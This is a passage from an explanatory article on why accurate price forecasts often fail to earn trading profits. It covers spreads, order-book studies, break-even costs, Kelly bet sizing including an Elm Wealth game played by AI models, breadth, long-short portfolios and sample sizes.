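A backtest that uses mid-prices would count a gain of one cent for each right prediction and a loss of one cent for each wrong one, for an average profit of 0.4 cents per share. Over 1,000 trades of 100 shares, it would show a profit of 400 dollars, even though the trader lost 600.

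The first change in the mid-price can be even smaller than a cent. If buyers take all 1,100 shares at 80.00, the best ask rises to 80.01 while the best bid stays at 79.99. The mid-price has risen half a cent, so a forecast of a rise was right, but a trader who bought at 80.00 and sells now gets 79.99.

With 70 percent accuracy and a one-cent spread, a trader needs average moves of more than 2.5 cents to make money. That usually means a longer horizon, where direction is harder to predict.

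### High accuracy in the order book

The one-cent case matters because order books are where researchers find some of the most reliable evidence that direction is predictable. The reason is fairly mechanical. If 5,000 shares are waiting at the best bid and 200 at the best ask, buyers need to take only 200 shares to push the price up. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, measured this with the queue imbalance:

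*I* = (shares at best bid − shares at best ask) / (shares at best bid + shares at best ask)

This measure runs from −1 to +1 and is 0.92 in this case. A study of ten Nasdaq shares throughout 2014 used it to predict the next change in the mid-price. Compared with a benchmark that ignores the queues, the measure improved predictions of direction by about 50 to 60 percent for shares below 50 dollars and by 10 to 30 percent for shares above 100 dollars.

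The one-cent example is also most realistic for the cheaper shares. Nasdaq prices move in steps of one cent, called ticks. On a cheap share the spread is usually a single tick, long queues build up at each price, and the next move is rarely more than a tick. The long queues make the direction easier to predict, but such small moves leave little to earn beyond the spread.

By 2018, Sirignano and Cont had shown that patterns in order data that predict price direction are widespread. They trained neural networks on every order, trade and cancellation for about 1,000 Nasdaq shares to predict whether the next change in the mid-price would be up or down. A network trained on all the shares together was more accurate than networks trained on single shares. A network trained on 464 shares and tested on 25 others predicted each of the 25 more accurately than a network trained on that share alone,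 by an average of 1.45 percentage points. Its accuracy was about the same in early 2017, more than a year after the training data ended.

Sirignano and Cont measured their networks' accuracy as the share of price changes predicted correctly, so periods when the price stands still don't count. A trader can match this measure by holding each position until the price next moves, which took 1.7 seconds on average, but for many shares that move is a cent or half a cent. Sirignano and Cont didn't subtract trading costs or calculate profits.

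Bleher, Bleher and Dimpfl (2020), in *From orders to prices*, modelled the arrival and cancellation of orders for the 30 shares in the main German index in early 2004. In their summary, they report accuracy of around 70 percent for models that use only past information. Outside the estimation sample, the models reached about 80 percent at a one-minute horizon and just under 75 percent at five minutes. They warn that market impact and order costs could still hamper a trading strategy based on these models.

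The way they define returns also raises the accuracy. They predict two returns, one from the best bid at the start of an interval to the best ask at the end, and one from the best ask at the start to the best bid at the end. If the price doesn't move, the first return is positive and the second is negative, each by the full spread. If one-minute moves were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the spread, always predicting a positive first return would be right 84 percent of the time.

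The results for the insurer Allianz fit this explanation. The simplest model was right about 81 percent of the time at one minute, but its forecasts explained only 1.4 percent of the variation in returns. Forecasts that weak would be right about 54 percent of the time if returns were centred on zero. The model was predicting the return a trader earns by buying and selling with market orders, so many of its correct predictions were that such a trade would lose money.

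Trading costs were harder to predict than prices. Bleher and colleagues also forecast the cost of a 100,000-euro round trip, but even on very short horizons their best model correctly predicted the direction of the next change only slightly more than half of the time.

### The probability of a correct complete transaction

Briola and colleagues built a measure around the two good decisions a trader needs for each profit, one to open the position and one to close it. They used DeepLOB, a neural network that reads the ten best prices on each side of the order book over the last 100 updates. It predicts whether the mid-price will be at least one tick higher ("up"), at least one tick lower ("down") or in between ("stable") after 10, 50 or 100 updates. For each year from 2017 to 2019, they trained it on 45 days and tested it on 10 later days.

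They sorted the 15 shares by average spread. The spread was at most about 1.5 ticks for the six large-tick shares, such as Bank of America and Pfizer, and about 3 ticks or more for the six small-tick shares, such as Alphabet and Goldman Sachs. The three medium-tick shares, Apple, AbbVie and Philip Morris, were in between. As in Gould and Bonart's study, the large-tick shares were much easier to predict. Over 50 updates, the Matthews correlation averaged 0.36 for large-tick shares, 0.085 for medium-tick shares and about 0.04 for small-tick shares. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the base rate can be very high. For example, Bank of America's mid-price was "stable" over 10 updates 94 percent of the time in the test data.

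Briola and colleagues then turned the labels into trades. The first "up" opens a long position, which stays open through any further "up" or "stable". The next "down" closes it and opens a short position, and so on. A transaction is complete when a position has been opened and closed. They count three things:

- PT, potential transactions, are the complete transactions that a trader would make by following the actual outcomes.
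- TT, total transactions, are those that a trader would make by following the predictions.
- CT, correct transactions, are those that appear in both lists.

The probability of a correct transaction is

*p*<sub>T</sub> = CT / (PT + TT − CT)

The denominator is the number of different transactions in the two lists together. Take an invented sequence of ten moments, with a dash for "stable", and three forecasters:

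| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual** | up | up | – | down | down | – | up | up | – | down |
| **Forecaster A** | up | – | – | down | – | – | up | – | – | down |
| **Forecaster B** | – | up | – | – | down | – | – | up | – | down |
| **Forecaster C** | up | up | – | – | down | – | up | up | – | down |

The actual outcomes give three transactions: long from moment 1 to 4, short from 4 to 7 and long from 7 to 10. Forecaster A is right at seven of the ten moments and makes exactly these three transactions, so the probability is 3 / (3 + 3 − 3), or 100 percent. Forecaster B is also right at seven moments but makes different transactions (2 to 5, 5 to 8 and 8 to 10), so the probability is 0 / 6, or zero. Forecaster C is wrong only at moment 4, but that mistake makes two transactions wrong, because the signal at that moment should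 have closed one and opened the next. The probability for C is therefore 1 / (3 + 3 − 1), or 20 percent, although C is right 90 percent of the time.

DeepLOB's probabilities ranged from 1 to 19 percent across the 15 shares and three horizons. The averages for each group were:

| | 10 updates | 50 updates | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small-tick shares** | 9.0% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| **Medium-tick shares** | 14.0% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
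| **Large-tick shares** | 10.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Using only the most confident predictions usually raises accuracy, but here it made the transactions worse. For Pfizer at 50 updates, the Matthews correlation was 0.38 on all predictions and 0.74 on those with a model probability of at least 90 percent, yet the probability of a correct transaction fell from 15 percent to zero. The 90 percent threshold excluded so many predictions that a trader would have missed the right moments to open or close.

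The measure is strict, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the forecasts lose money. Forecaster B is one moment late on most trades but might still catch part of each move. The measure also leaves out costs. On a large-tick share, a correct transaction may gain one cent at the mid-price, and the spread would cancel that gain. Briola and colleagues chose not to run a backtest because historical data can't show whether the trader would have acted in time, whether every order would have been filled or how the orders would have moved the price. Their probabilities show how rarely the forecasts produced the right pair of trades, but not how much a trader would have earned.

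### Traders who don't pay the spread

Order-book forecasts can still save money for investors who would trade anyway. Suppose an investor has already decided to buy the share in the example book today. The investor will pay the ask whether the purchase happens now or a few seconds later, so the spread is not an extra cost of using the forecast. The investor buys immediately if the forecast is "up" and waits for the next one-cent move if it is "down". With 70 percent accuracy, waiting saves a cent 70 percent of the time and costs an extra cent 30 percent of the time, an average saving of 0.4 cents a share. If half of the forecasts are "down", the investor saves an average of 0.2 cents a share compared with always buying at once, or 2,000 dollars on a million shares. Because the possible saving and the possible loss from waiting are both one cent, the break-even accuracy is 50 percent.

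Market makers, which keep both a buy and a sell order in the book and try to earn the spread between them, can also use such forecasts. A market maker that expects the price to fall can withdraw its buy order first. Gould and Bonart mention a trading algorithm of this type that Cartea and colleagues designed around the queue imbalance, and add that forecasts can help traders choose between limit and market orders.

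A trader who wants to profit from the forecast alone could also try a limit order. By buying at the bid of 79.99 instead of the ask of 80.00, the trader gains one cent a share when the forecast is right and loses one cent when it is wrong, even when later selling with a market order. At 70 percent accuracy, that looks like an average profit of 0.4 cents a share.

A limit order may not trade, and it is most likely to trade when the forecast is wrong. A buy order at the bid needs a seller, and few people sell when the price is about to rise, so the price moves away while the order waits. If the price is about to fall, sellers trade through the whole queue at the bid, including this order. Queue imbalance adds to the problem because the signal for a rise is a long queue of buyers, and a new order joins the back of it.

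Suppose the order trades 20 percent of the time when the price then rises and 90 percent of the time when it falls. Of 100 "up" forecasts, the 70 that are right lead to 14 purchases and the 30 that are wrong lead to 27. Although the forecasts are 70 percent accurate, the price rises after only 14 of the 41 purchases, or 34 percent, and the trader loses an average of 0.32 cents a share. The trader would avoid a loss only if the order traded at most 7/3 times as often before a fall as before a rise.

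Many researchers have studied how to predict whether and when a limit order will trade. Arroyo, Cartea and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Attentive Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books*, trained a neural network to estimate how long an order will wait at different price levels. *Fill Probabilities in a Limit Order Book with State-Dependent Stochastic Order Flows* (2024) derives formulas for the chance that an order trades at the best price or one level behind it, and the results match currency-market data well. A trader also needs to know whether that chance differs before rises and falls. In the example, the order trades 41 percent of the time overall, which would be no problem if the rate were the same before both.

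### Break-even cost

Instead of fixing the cost and asking how accurate a forecast must be, a researcher can take the forecast as given and ask how much cost it could bear. The break-even cost is

*c*\* = total return before costs / total turnover

The break-even cost, *c*\*, is the charge per unit traded at which the profit disappears. A round trip involves two trades, so it can cost up to 2*c*\* before the strategy loses money. Researchers can calculate *c*\* without guessing what each market charges. Lopez-Lira and Tang's news portfolio stopped making money at a charge of about 18 basis points, according to a similar calculation for the whole portfolio.

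Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, calculated it separately for 65 markets, mostly futures contracts. They trained 16 types of model on daily data to choose positions that maximized the Sharpe ratio, and tested them on data from 2010 to 2024. They took larger positions in calmer markets so that each position carried about the same risk. The best model, VLSTM, weights its inputs and then passes them to an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences. It had a hit rate of 58.8 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 2.40 before costs. Another variant of the LSTM, xLSTM, had a hit rate of 56.8 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 1.79, but traded half as much.

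| Contract | VLSTM, yearly return before costs | VLSTM, yearly turnover | VLSTM, break-even cost (basis points) | xLSTM, break-even cost (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumber | 24.9% | 81 | 30.8 | 33.9 |
| Coffee | 7.4% | 64 | 11.5 | −5.0 |
| S&P 500 | 8.0% | 107 | 7.4 | 19.3 |
| US 10-year note | 4.2% | 411 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| US 2-year note | 0.9% | 2,219 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Swiss franc | −2.7% | 212 | −1.3 | −5.9 |

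Turnover is measured in multiples of capital. A negative break-even cost means the model lost money before costs. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues estimate that trading these futures typically costs about 1 basis point or less. VLSTM's break-even cost was below 1 basis point for 15 of the 65 contracts and negative for four of those.

A break-even cost is useful only when compared with the actual cost of trading in the same market. Lumber has the highest break-even cost, but few people trade lumber futures, so a large order would move the price a lot. The 2-year note is one of the cheapest contracts to trade, but its price moves so little that the model needed enormous positions to reach its target risk. A trading cost of a tenth of a basis point would have wiped out the profit on the note.

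In the S&P 500 row, VLSTM earned 8.0 percent a year before costs and xLSTM earned 5.0 percent, but xLSTM's turnover was 26 compared with VLSTM's 107, so its break-even trading cost was more than twice as high. However, xLSTM lost money before costs on 19 of the 65 contracts.

Averaged over all 65 contracts, VLSTM earned 5.0 percent a year before costs on a turnover of 213, which gives a break-even cost of 2.4 basis points. The US 2-year note and its German equivalent, the Euro-Schatz, account for 30 percent of that turnover but less than 2 percent of the return. Without them, the break-even cost would be 3.3 basis points.

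Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues also deducted flat costs of up to 5 basis points from the combined portfolios, and report that VLSTM stayed ahead at every cost level. On average, VLSTM's portfolio returned 24.0 percent a year on a turnover of 967, and xLSTM's returned 17.9 percent on 483. But if costs are subtracted from these averages, xLSTM should earn more than VLSTM at any cost above about 1.3 basis points, even though its hit rate is two percentage points lower.

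## Position size and portfolio construction

The break-even formulas so far assume that the trader stakes the same amount on every prediction. Suppose a trader makes ten predictions on moves of exactly 1 percent and gets seven right. With 1,000 dollars on each, the trader gains 70 dollars and loses 30, for a net profit of 40 dollars. If the stake on each of the three wrong predictions is 3,000 dollars instead, the loss rises to 90 dollars, and the trader ends up 20 dollars down with the same 70 percent accuracy.

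A trader who bets most heavily when overconfident can end up with those stakes unintentionally. Even a trader who always stakes the same share of wealth can lose almost everything despite good predictions if that share is too large.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose that a bet pays even odds, so a right prediction gains the amount staked and a wrong one loses it. The trader is right with probability *p* and stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Because the results multiply, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

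growth per bet = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

The growth is highest where the derivative is zero, at *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives

*f* = 2*p* − 1

John Kelly of Bell Labs published the general rule in 1956. At 70 percent accuracy, the best stake is 40 percent of wealth:

| Share of wealth staked | Log growth per bet | 1,000 dollars after 100 bets, 70 of them right |
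|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.035 | $33,500 |
| 20% | 0.061 | $432,000 |
| 40% | 0.082 | $3.7 million |
| 60% | 0.054 | $224,000 |
| 80% | −0.071 | $0.79 |

Growth turns negative at a stake of about 72 percent of wealth, although every bet still has a positive expected profit. With a stake of 80 percent, the expected profit is 32 percent of wealth per bet, twice as much as with a stake of 40 percent. But that average comes from a few traders who are right far more often than 70 times in 100. Fewer than one in four traders who stake 80 percent would have any profit after 100 bets.

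The Kelly rule needs the true value of *p*, but traders have only an estimate. If a trader believes the accuracy is 70 percent when it is really 55 percent, the rule's 40 percent stake shrinks wealth by about 4.5 percent per bet. Many traders therefore stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. In this example, a quarter of the Kelly amount is 10 percent, which is the full Kelly stake for an accuracy of 55 percent and still gives 43 percent of the maximum growth if the accuracy is 70 percent.

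Shares rarely double or go to zero in a day, so a trader who follows Kelly in a share index may need leverage, which means holding a position larger than the trader's own capital. With 10 times leverage, a 1 percent move in the index changes the trader's wealth by 10 percent. Two approximations replace the formulas above:

best leverage = average return / variance of returns

growth = average return − variance / 2

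In the second formula, the average return rises in proportion to leverage, but the variance rises with the square of leverage, so beyond some point more leverage reduces growth.

### Trading on tomorrow's news

Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes a game the investment firm ran in November 2023 with 118 young adults, nearly all graduate students in finance or business. Each got $50 and saw the front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* from 15 days between 2008 and 2022, with the market moves blacked out. For a Wednesday paper, which covers Tuesday's news, the players traded at Monday's closing prices and Elm closed their positions at Tuesday's. They could go long or short in the S&P 500 and in 30-year US government bonds, with up to 50 times leverage in each.

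The students were right on 51.5 percent of about 2,000 trades. They finished with 51.62 dollars on average, but 45 percent of them lost money and 16 percent went bust. They used more than 20 times leverage on about 30 percent of the days they traded, and they did not bet more on the days when more of them were right. They were right on 56.2 percent of bond trades and 48.2 percent of share trades, but they traded shares more often and with more leverage.

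Elm calculated what the same predictions would have earned with steadier position sizes. A player who expected to be right 55 percent of the time could reasonably have assumed a Sharpe ratio of 0.1 per trade. Dividing this ratio by a daily standard deviation of 1.75 percent for shares and 1.25 percent for bonds gives Kelly leverage of about 6 and 8 times. If every player had used those sizes, the average gain would have been 10 percent and nobody would have gone bust. Four percent of players would have lost more than half their money, compared with about 28 percent in the real game.

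Five professional traders, including the founder of a large hedge fund and a former senior trader at the trading firm Jane Street, also played. They were right 63 percent of the time and all made money, with an average return of 130 percent and a median of 60 percent. They skipped about a third of the possible trades and bet heavily on others. One finished with 5.6 times the starting money, and the other four gained just under 50 percent on average.

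Elm calculates that better fixed stakes would have raised the students' average gain only from 3.2 to 10 percent, which gives limited support to its view that the gap between the two groups came mostly from bet sizing. Sensible bet sizes would have saved the students from ruin, but the professionals also predicted better and seem to have known when their predictions were worth a large bet.

In June 2026, Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) reported the same game with four AI models. Elm told them to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor would, starting with 1 million dollars. These are averages over ten rounds with the standard versions of the models:

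| Model | Hit rate | Average leverage, shares | Average leverage, bonds | Sharpe ratio per day | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 60.7% | 10.8 | 7.8 | 0.31 | $2,594,258 |
| **ChatGPT** | 54.3% | 6.9 | 5.6 | 0.21 | $1,472,347 |
| **Grok** | 48.8% | 11.9 | 11.3 | 0.12 | $968,181 |
| **Gemini** | 42.3% | 11.7 | 11.2 | 0.02 | $492,357 |

Grok and Gemini were wrong more than half the time but had positive average daily returns, because they made more on their right predictions than they lost on their wrong ones. They still lost money overall because their bets were too large. Grok earned 4.46 percent a day on average with a standard deviation of 34.8 percent, so by the formula above its wealth shrank by about 1.6 percent a day. According to Elm, Grok would have finished with 1.27 million dollars if it had cut every bet by 60 percent, and Gemini with 1.005 million if it had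 cut every bet by 90 percent.

Elm then ran stronger versions of the models, and ran them again after telling them to read its book on bet sizing. The results for two of the models separate the effect of prediction from that of size:

| | Hit rate | Average leverage, shares | Average leverage, bonds | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini, standard** | 42.3% | 11.7 | 11.2 | $492,357 |
| **Gemini, stronger** | 55.3% | 14.6 | 17.6 | $530,322 |
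| **Gemini, stronger, with the book** | 57.9% | 3.3 | 3.7 | $1,297,241 |
| **Claude, standard** | 60.7% | 10.8 | 7.8 | $2,594,258 |
| **Claude, stronger** | 67.9% | 5.2 | 3.8 | $3,335,220 |
| **Claude, stronger, with the book** | 65.3% | 1.7 | 1.1 | $1,365,531 |

Gemini's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, but this earned it less than $40,000 because it also increased its leverage. Following the book's advice to make smaller bets then more than doubled its final wealth, with little change in accuracy. Claude was right about two-thirds of the time, and the same advice reduced its average final wealth by about $2 million. Elm thinks the book may have made the models slightly too cautious.

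The hit rates are weak evidence about how well these models predict markets. All ten rounds used the same 15 days, so each model faced only 30 different trades. Those days also fall within the period that the models' training text covers. Elm told the models not to use market data and checked the written reasoning of all except Grok. The effect of leverage on final wealth doesn't depend on how the models achieved their accuracy.

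When Elm asked the four models how to bet on a biased coin, all of them explained the Kelly rule correctly, but they didn't apply it to shares and bonds.

### Larger stakes on stronger forecasts

By the Kelly rule, a trader should stake more on a prediction with a 70 percent chance of being right than on one with 55 percent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, tested this on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. A contract that costs *q* dollars and pays out with probability *p* has a Kelly stake of

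*f* = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

which is 2*p* − 1 when the price is 50 cents. Their trading system, Raven-Agent, stakes a quarter of this amount, with limits on each position and on total risk.

A replay of Raven-Agent's archived forecasts tested different trading rules. Raven-Agent rejected forecasts with stale data, low confidence or too little trading in the market, which left 42 trades. At a fixed 10 dollars each, these trades lost 20 dollars, or 4.7 percent of the money staked. With quarter-Kelly stakes, the same trades gained 131 dollars, or 15.9 percent. Both the sample and the dollar amounts are small.

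Another rule in the test set stakes in proportion to the gap between the stated probability and the market price. It traded 58 forecasts, including those that Raven-Agent rejected, and lost 55.5 percent, while a fixed stake on the same forecasts lost 10.7 percent. The rule put the most money on the forecasts that differed most from the market price, and these were often the worst.

*Prediction Arena* (2026) tested AI models on prediction markets and found that those whose first purchase in each market was right more often tended to finish with more money. When models added to a position, some were right more than 80 percent of the time and others less than 40 percent.

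If the strength of a forecast is reliable, a trader gains from setting position sizes by it. If forecasts and returns follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.156, the forecast direction is right 55 percent of the time. A trader who then makes 252 independent bets a year with equal stakes gets a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 before costs. Making stakes proportional to the size of the forecast raises the ratio to 2.45 without changing accuracy.

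### The number of independent bets

Suppose that each bet gains or loses one unit and that the trader makes *n* independent bets a year. The average profit per bet is 2*p* − 1 and its standard deviation is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Over a year the average profit grows with *n* and the standard deviation with √*n*, so before costs

Sharpe ratio = (2*p* − 1) / (2√(*p*(1 − *p*))) × √*n*

An accuracy of 70 percent on four bets a year gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.87. An accuracy of 51 percent on 2,500 bets gives 1.0. Solving for *n* gives the number of bets needed for a ratio of 1:

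| Accuracy | Independent bets a year for a Sharpe ratio of 1 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 5.25 |
| 60% | 24 |
| 55% | 99 |
| 52% | 624 |
| 51% | 2,499 |

Each bet at 51 percent earns only 2 percent of the size of the move, so the trader also needs very low costs.

Richard Grinold published a more general version in 1989, the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio ≈ information coefficient × √breadth

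The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The fundamental law of active management approximates it as the information coefficient, which is the correlation between forecasts and later returns, times the square root of breadth, which is the number of independent forecasts in a year. When each bet wins or loses one unit, and rises and falls are equally common, a classifier with accuracy *p* has an information coefficient of 2*p* − 1. With 70 percent accuracy and four independent bets a year, the law gives an information ratio of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The exact value is 0.87, slightly higher because the approximation works best for weak forecasts.

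These formulas depend heavily on the forecasts being independent. A model that forecasts the next 20 days' return every day makes 252 forecasts a year, but consecutive forecasts cover almost the same period. A year has only about 12 or 13 non-overlapping 20-day periods.

Bets made on the same day can overlap as well, because most shares tend to rise and fall together. If the profits on *n* bets all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, they reduce risk only as much as

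effective number of bets = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent bets would.

| Correlation between bets | Effective number of bets among 500 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 |

A trader who bets on 500 shares every day with 51 percent accuracy would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of 7.1 if the bets were independent. If the correlation between the bets were 0.2, the ratio would be 0.71, because the 500 bets would act like about five independent ones. Adding another 500 shares at the same correlation would barely raise the ratio.

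A trader can recover much of the lost breadth by going long some shares and short others. Suppose the correlation of 0.2 comes entirely from market movements, and every share responds equally to them. If the trader buys 250 of the 500 shares and sells short the other 250, the market's movements cancel. The standard deviation of the portfolio's return is then about one-eleventh of what it would be with all 500 held long. Real shares also move together by industry, size and recent performance, so some correlation between the bets usually remains.

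### Ranking shares into long and short portfolios

Researchers often build a long-short portfolio by sorting. On each trading date they rank all the shares by forecast, buy the top tenth and sell short the bottom tenth. The forecast only has to rank shares that do better above those that do worse slightly more often than chance, even if it is wrong about whether a particular share will rise.

Suppose that 500 shares have daily returns with a standard deviation of 2 percent around the day's average, and that forecasts have a correlation of 0.03 with those returns. The forecasts are right about whether a share will beat the average only 51 percent of the time. Forecasts in the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so these shares should beat the average by 1.75 × 0.03 × 2 percent, or 0.105 percent. The bottom tenth should lag by the same amount. A portfolio that buys the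 top tenth and shorts an equal amount of the bottom tenth should earn 0.21 percent a day before costs, or about 53 percent a year.

If all the shares change every day, the trader sells the old long positions and buys new ones, then buys back the old short positions and sells new ones short. That makes four trades a day for each dollar invested on one side. At 5 basis points per trade, the cost is 0.20 percent a day, which leaves almost no profit.

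Fischer and Krauss (2018) used this kind of portfolio in an early study with neural networks, *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*. Each day, their network estimated the probability that each share in the S&P 500 would beat the median share. They bought the shares with the highest probabilities and sold short those with the lowest. The study became a standard reference for applying a modestly accurate classifier to many shares.

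*StockGPT* (Mai, 2024) applies the design of a language model to share returns. The model takes a share's last 256 daily returns and gives a probability for each possible range of the next day's return. Mai trained it once, on US data up to 2000, and tested it on 2001 to 2023. Its forecasts had a correlation of about 11 percent with the next day's returns across shares, which would correspond to an accuracy of roughly 53.5 percent if both were normally distributed.

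Every portfolio below goes long the top tenth and short the bottom tenth by the same forecasts, before costs. In the value-weighted ones, the money in each share is proportional to the company's market value:

| Portfolio | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal weights, all companies** | 230% | 10 |
| **Equal weights, without the smallest 10%** | 119% | 6.5 |
| **Equal weights, without the smallest 30%** | 50% | 2.9 |
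| **Value weights, without the smallest 10%** | 27% | 1.0 |
| **Equal weights, without the smallest 10%, one day late** | 26% | 1.7 |
| **Value weights, without the smallest 10%, one day late** | 6% | 0.2 |

Much of the profit comes from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. Mai calculated that the equal-weighted return would fall from 119 to 69 percent if every position changed every day at a cost of 5 basis points per trade. The real costs for small companies would often be higher.

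The simulated trades happen at the same closing prices that the forecasts use. The last trade of the day in a small company may have been at the bid or the ask, so the price can seem to bounce back the next day although nobody could have earned the difference. The drop from 119 to 26 percent with a one-day delay could come from such bounces, from a real pattern that lasts only a day, or both.

Value weighting also reduces diversification. If one company makes up half of a portfolio and 49 others share the rest equally, the portfolio is about as diversified as one split equally among four companies, even if all the returns are independent. That helps explain why the value-weighted StockGPT portfolio once fell 76 percent from its peak, while the equal-weighted one never fell more than 24 percent.

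Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *When Price Charts Rhyme*. They draw each share's last 20 days as a chart, use an image model to find the 1,000 most similar charts from earlier years, and take the average return after those charts as the forecast. In tests on 2001 to 2025, a weekly portfolio built from these forecasts earned 85 percent a year with equal weights, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.37. With value weights that limit the influence of the largest companies, it earned 28 percent, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.38. With equal weights and only shares priced at 5 dollars or more, it earned 36 percent.

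Chen and colleagues also sorted companies by how hard their shares are to trade and sell short. Shares with high forecasts outperformed those with low forecasts by 14 percent a year in the easiest fifth of companies and by 119 percent in the hardest. Deducting trading costs of 10 basis points per trade for the largest companies and 20 for the rest cut the equal-weighted return from 85 to 55 percent. The same costs turned a 26 percent return from an earlier version of the image model, which was not trained on share returns, into a 6 percent loss. Holding positions for four weeks instead of one reduced turnover by 71 percent and left a profit.

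### The same forecasts in different portfolios

Small choices about which assets enter a portfolio can matter more than the forecasts. Pang and Wang (2026), in *The Cryptocurrency Trend Factor Revisited*, re-examined a published strategy that ranks cryptocurrencies by a mixture of trend indicators, buys the top fifth and sells short the bottom fifth. They corrected errors in the original code, some of which let later prices affect earlier decisions. The corrected forecasts had a correlation of about 0.99 with the original ones on coins that both versions covered, but the strategy's average return fell from 4.07 percent a week to 0.05 percent, and its annualized Sharpe ratio fell from 2.08 to 0.01.

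The two versions made forecasts for different sets of coins, which moved the boundaries of the top and bottom fifths and changed the weights. The corrected portfolio lost heavily on concentrated short positions. When Pang and Wang removed a single coin, INNBCL, from the whole history, the corrected strategy earned 2.66 percent a week with a Sharpe ratio of 1.21. A trader could not have known in advance to exclude that coin, so this result is weak evidence of what the strategy would have earned.

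The number of shares that a trader buys can also reverse a comparison between forecasts. Ramdowar (2026), in *When Is Fresh AI Stock Analysis Worth It?*, compared two sets of three-month forecasts for 203 shares on the iPulse AI platform, which belongs to Ramdowar's own company. One set came from new AI-written reports. The other took the growth rates in the previous reports and applied them to current prices, without any new analysis. In the two periods when the underlying AI model stayed the same, the results were:

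| | Average forecast error | Return on the top 10 shares | Return on the top 30 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New reports** | 13.51 points | 4.98% | 6.00% |
| **Old growth rates, current prices** | 13.55 points | 13.87% | 1.48% |

The two sets of forecasts have almost identical errors, but their top-10 lists had only one, four and four shares in common in the study's three periods. The average error covers all 203 shares, while the return depends on the few at the top, where a small change in a forecast can replace one share with another. Two three-month periods are too few to say which set is better. In a separate test, which chose shares by one-year forecasts, the ten picks from new reports returned 22.45 percent after costs in one period, but would have returned 2.22 percent if the money for Moderna had been left in cash.

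In a larger comparison, *FactorBench*, Wang and Ventre (2026) tested nine automated methods for finding trading signals, from evolutionary search to language-model agents, and an older public set of formulas called Alpha101. They used large companies in five stock markets. For each method, they combined the signals into one score per share and held the top-scoring fifth for 20 days at a time. In the test years, 2024 and 2025, these portfolios returned between 22.4 and 31.2 percent a year after costs of 10 basis points per trade. Part of that return came from owning shares while markets rose. When they also sold short the bottom fifth, returns fell to between 0.3 and 6.5 percent.

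The correlation between score and later return was 0.025 for R&D-Agent, the method with the highest return, and 0.024 for Alpha101. An average market had 156 shares and about 12.6 periods of 20 days a year, which gives about 1,970 bets a year. If those bets were independent, the fundamental law would give both methods an information ratio of about 1.1. After costs, the Sharpe ratios of their long-short portfolios were 0.68 for R&D-Agent and 0.32 for Alpha101. Costs explain part of the gap, and the bets were probably not independent. Some long-short portfolios also went from a profit to a loss, or the reverse, when Wang and Ventre weighted all signals equally instead of estimating the weights from past data.

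With this many choices in building a portfolio, a trader needs to know whether its return comes from the forecasts. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) compared 100 portfolio models, trained by reinforcement learning, with 200 portfolios of randomly chosen shares that had the same turnover. After the same costs, the trained and random portfolios had the same range of returns, and their medians differed by less than one percentage point. Because turnover was equal, the comparison isolates the effect of choosing shares, and the trained models' choices added almost nothing to returns in this test.

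## Chance, repeated testing and fading returns

A forecaster without skill will sometimes get 70 percent of forecasts right by chance, and a researcher who tries enough models will eventually find one with such a record. How strongly a record indicates skill depends on how many independent forecasts it contains and how many other records the researcher searched. Even real skill can stop being profitable once other traders discover the same pattern.

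### How many forecasts are enough

If a forecaster's true accuracy is *b* and the forecasts are independent, the accuracy measured over *n* forecasts varies around *b* with

standard error = √(*b*(1 − *b*) / *n*)

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 forecasts right. For a coin-tosser, *b* is 50 percent and the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 70 percent is four standard errors above that. A coin-tosser would do that well less than once in 20,000 attempts. If the base rate is 68 percent, however, always predicting "up" has a standard error of 4.7 points, and 70 percent is only 0.43 standard errors above the base rate. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 68 percent would get 70 or more right in over a third of such tests.

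The number of forecasts at which 70 percent differs significantly from 68 percent, in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, is

*n* = 1.645² × 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

That is almost six years of daily forecasts or 122 years of monthly ones. Even then, a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent would pass only half the time, because its measured accuracy falls below 70 percent as often as above it. It would need about 3,320 forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of passing. Comparing the model with always-up date by date can reduce the number of forecasts needed, since the two differ only when the model predicts "down". If it does so one time in ten, a two-point gap is significant after about 680 forecasts.

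### Overlapping forecasts

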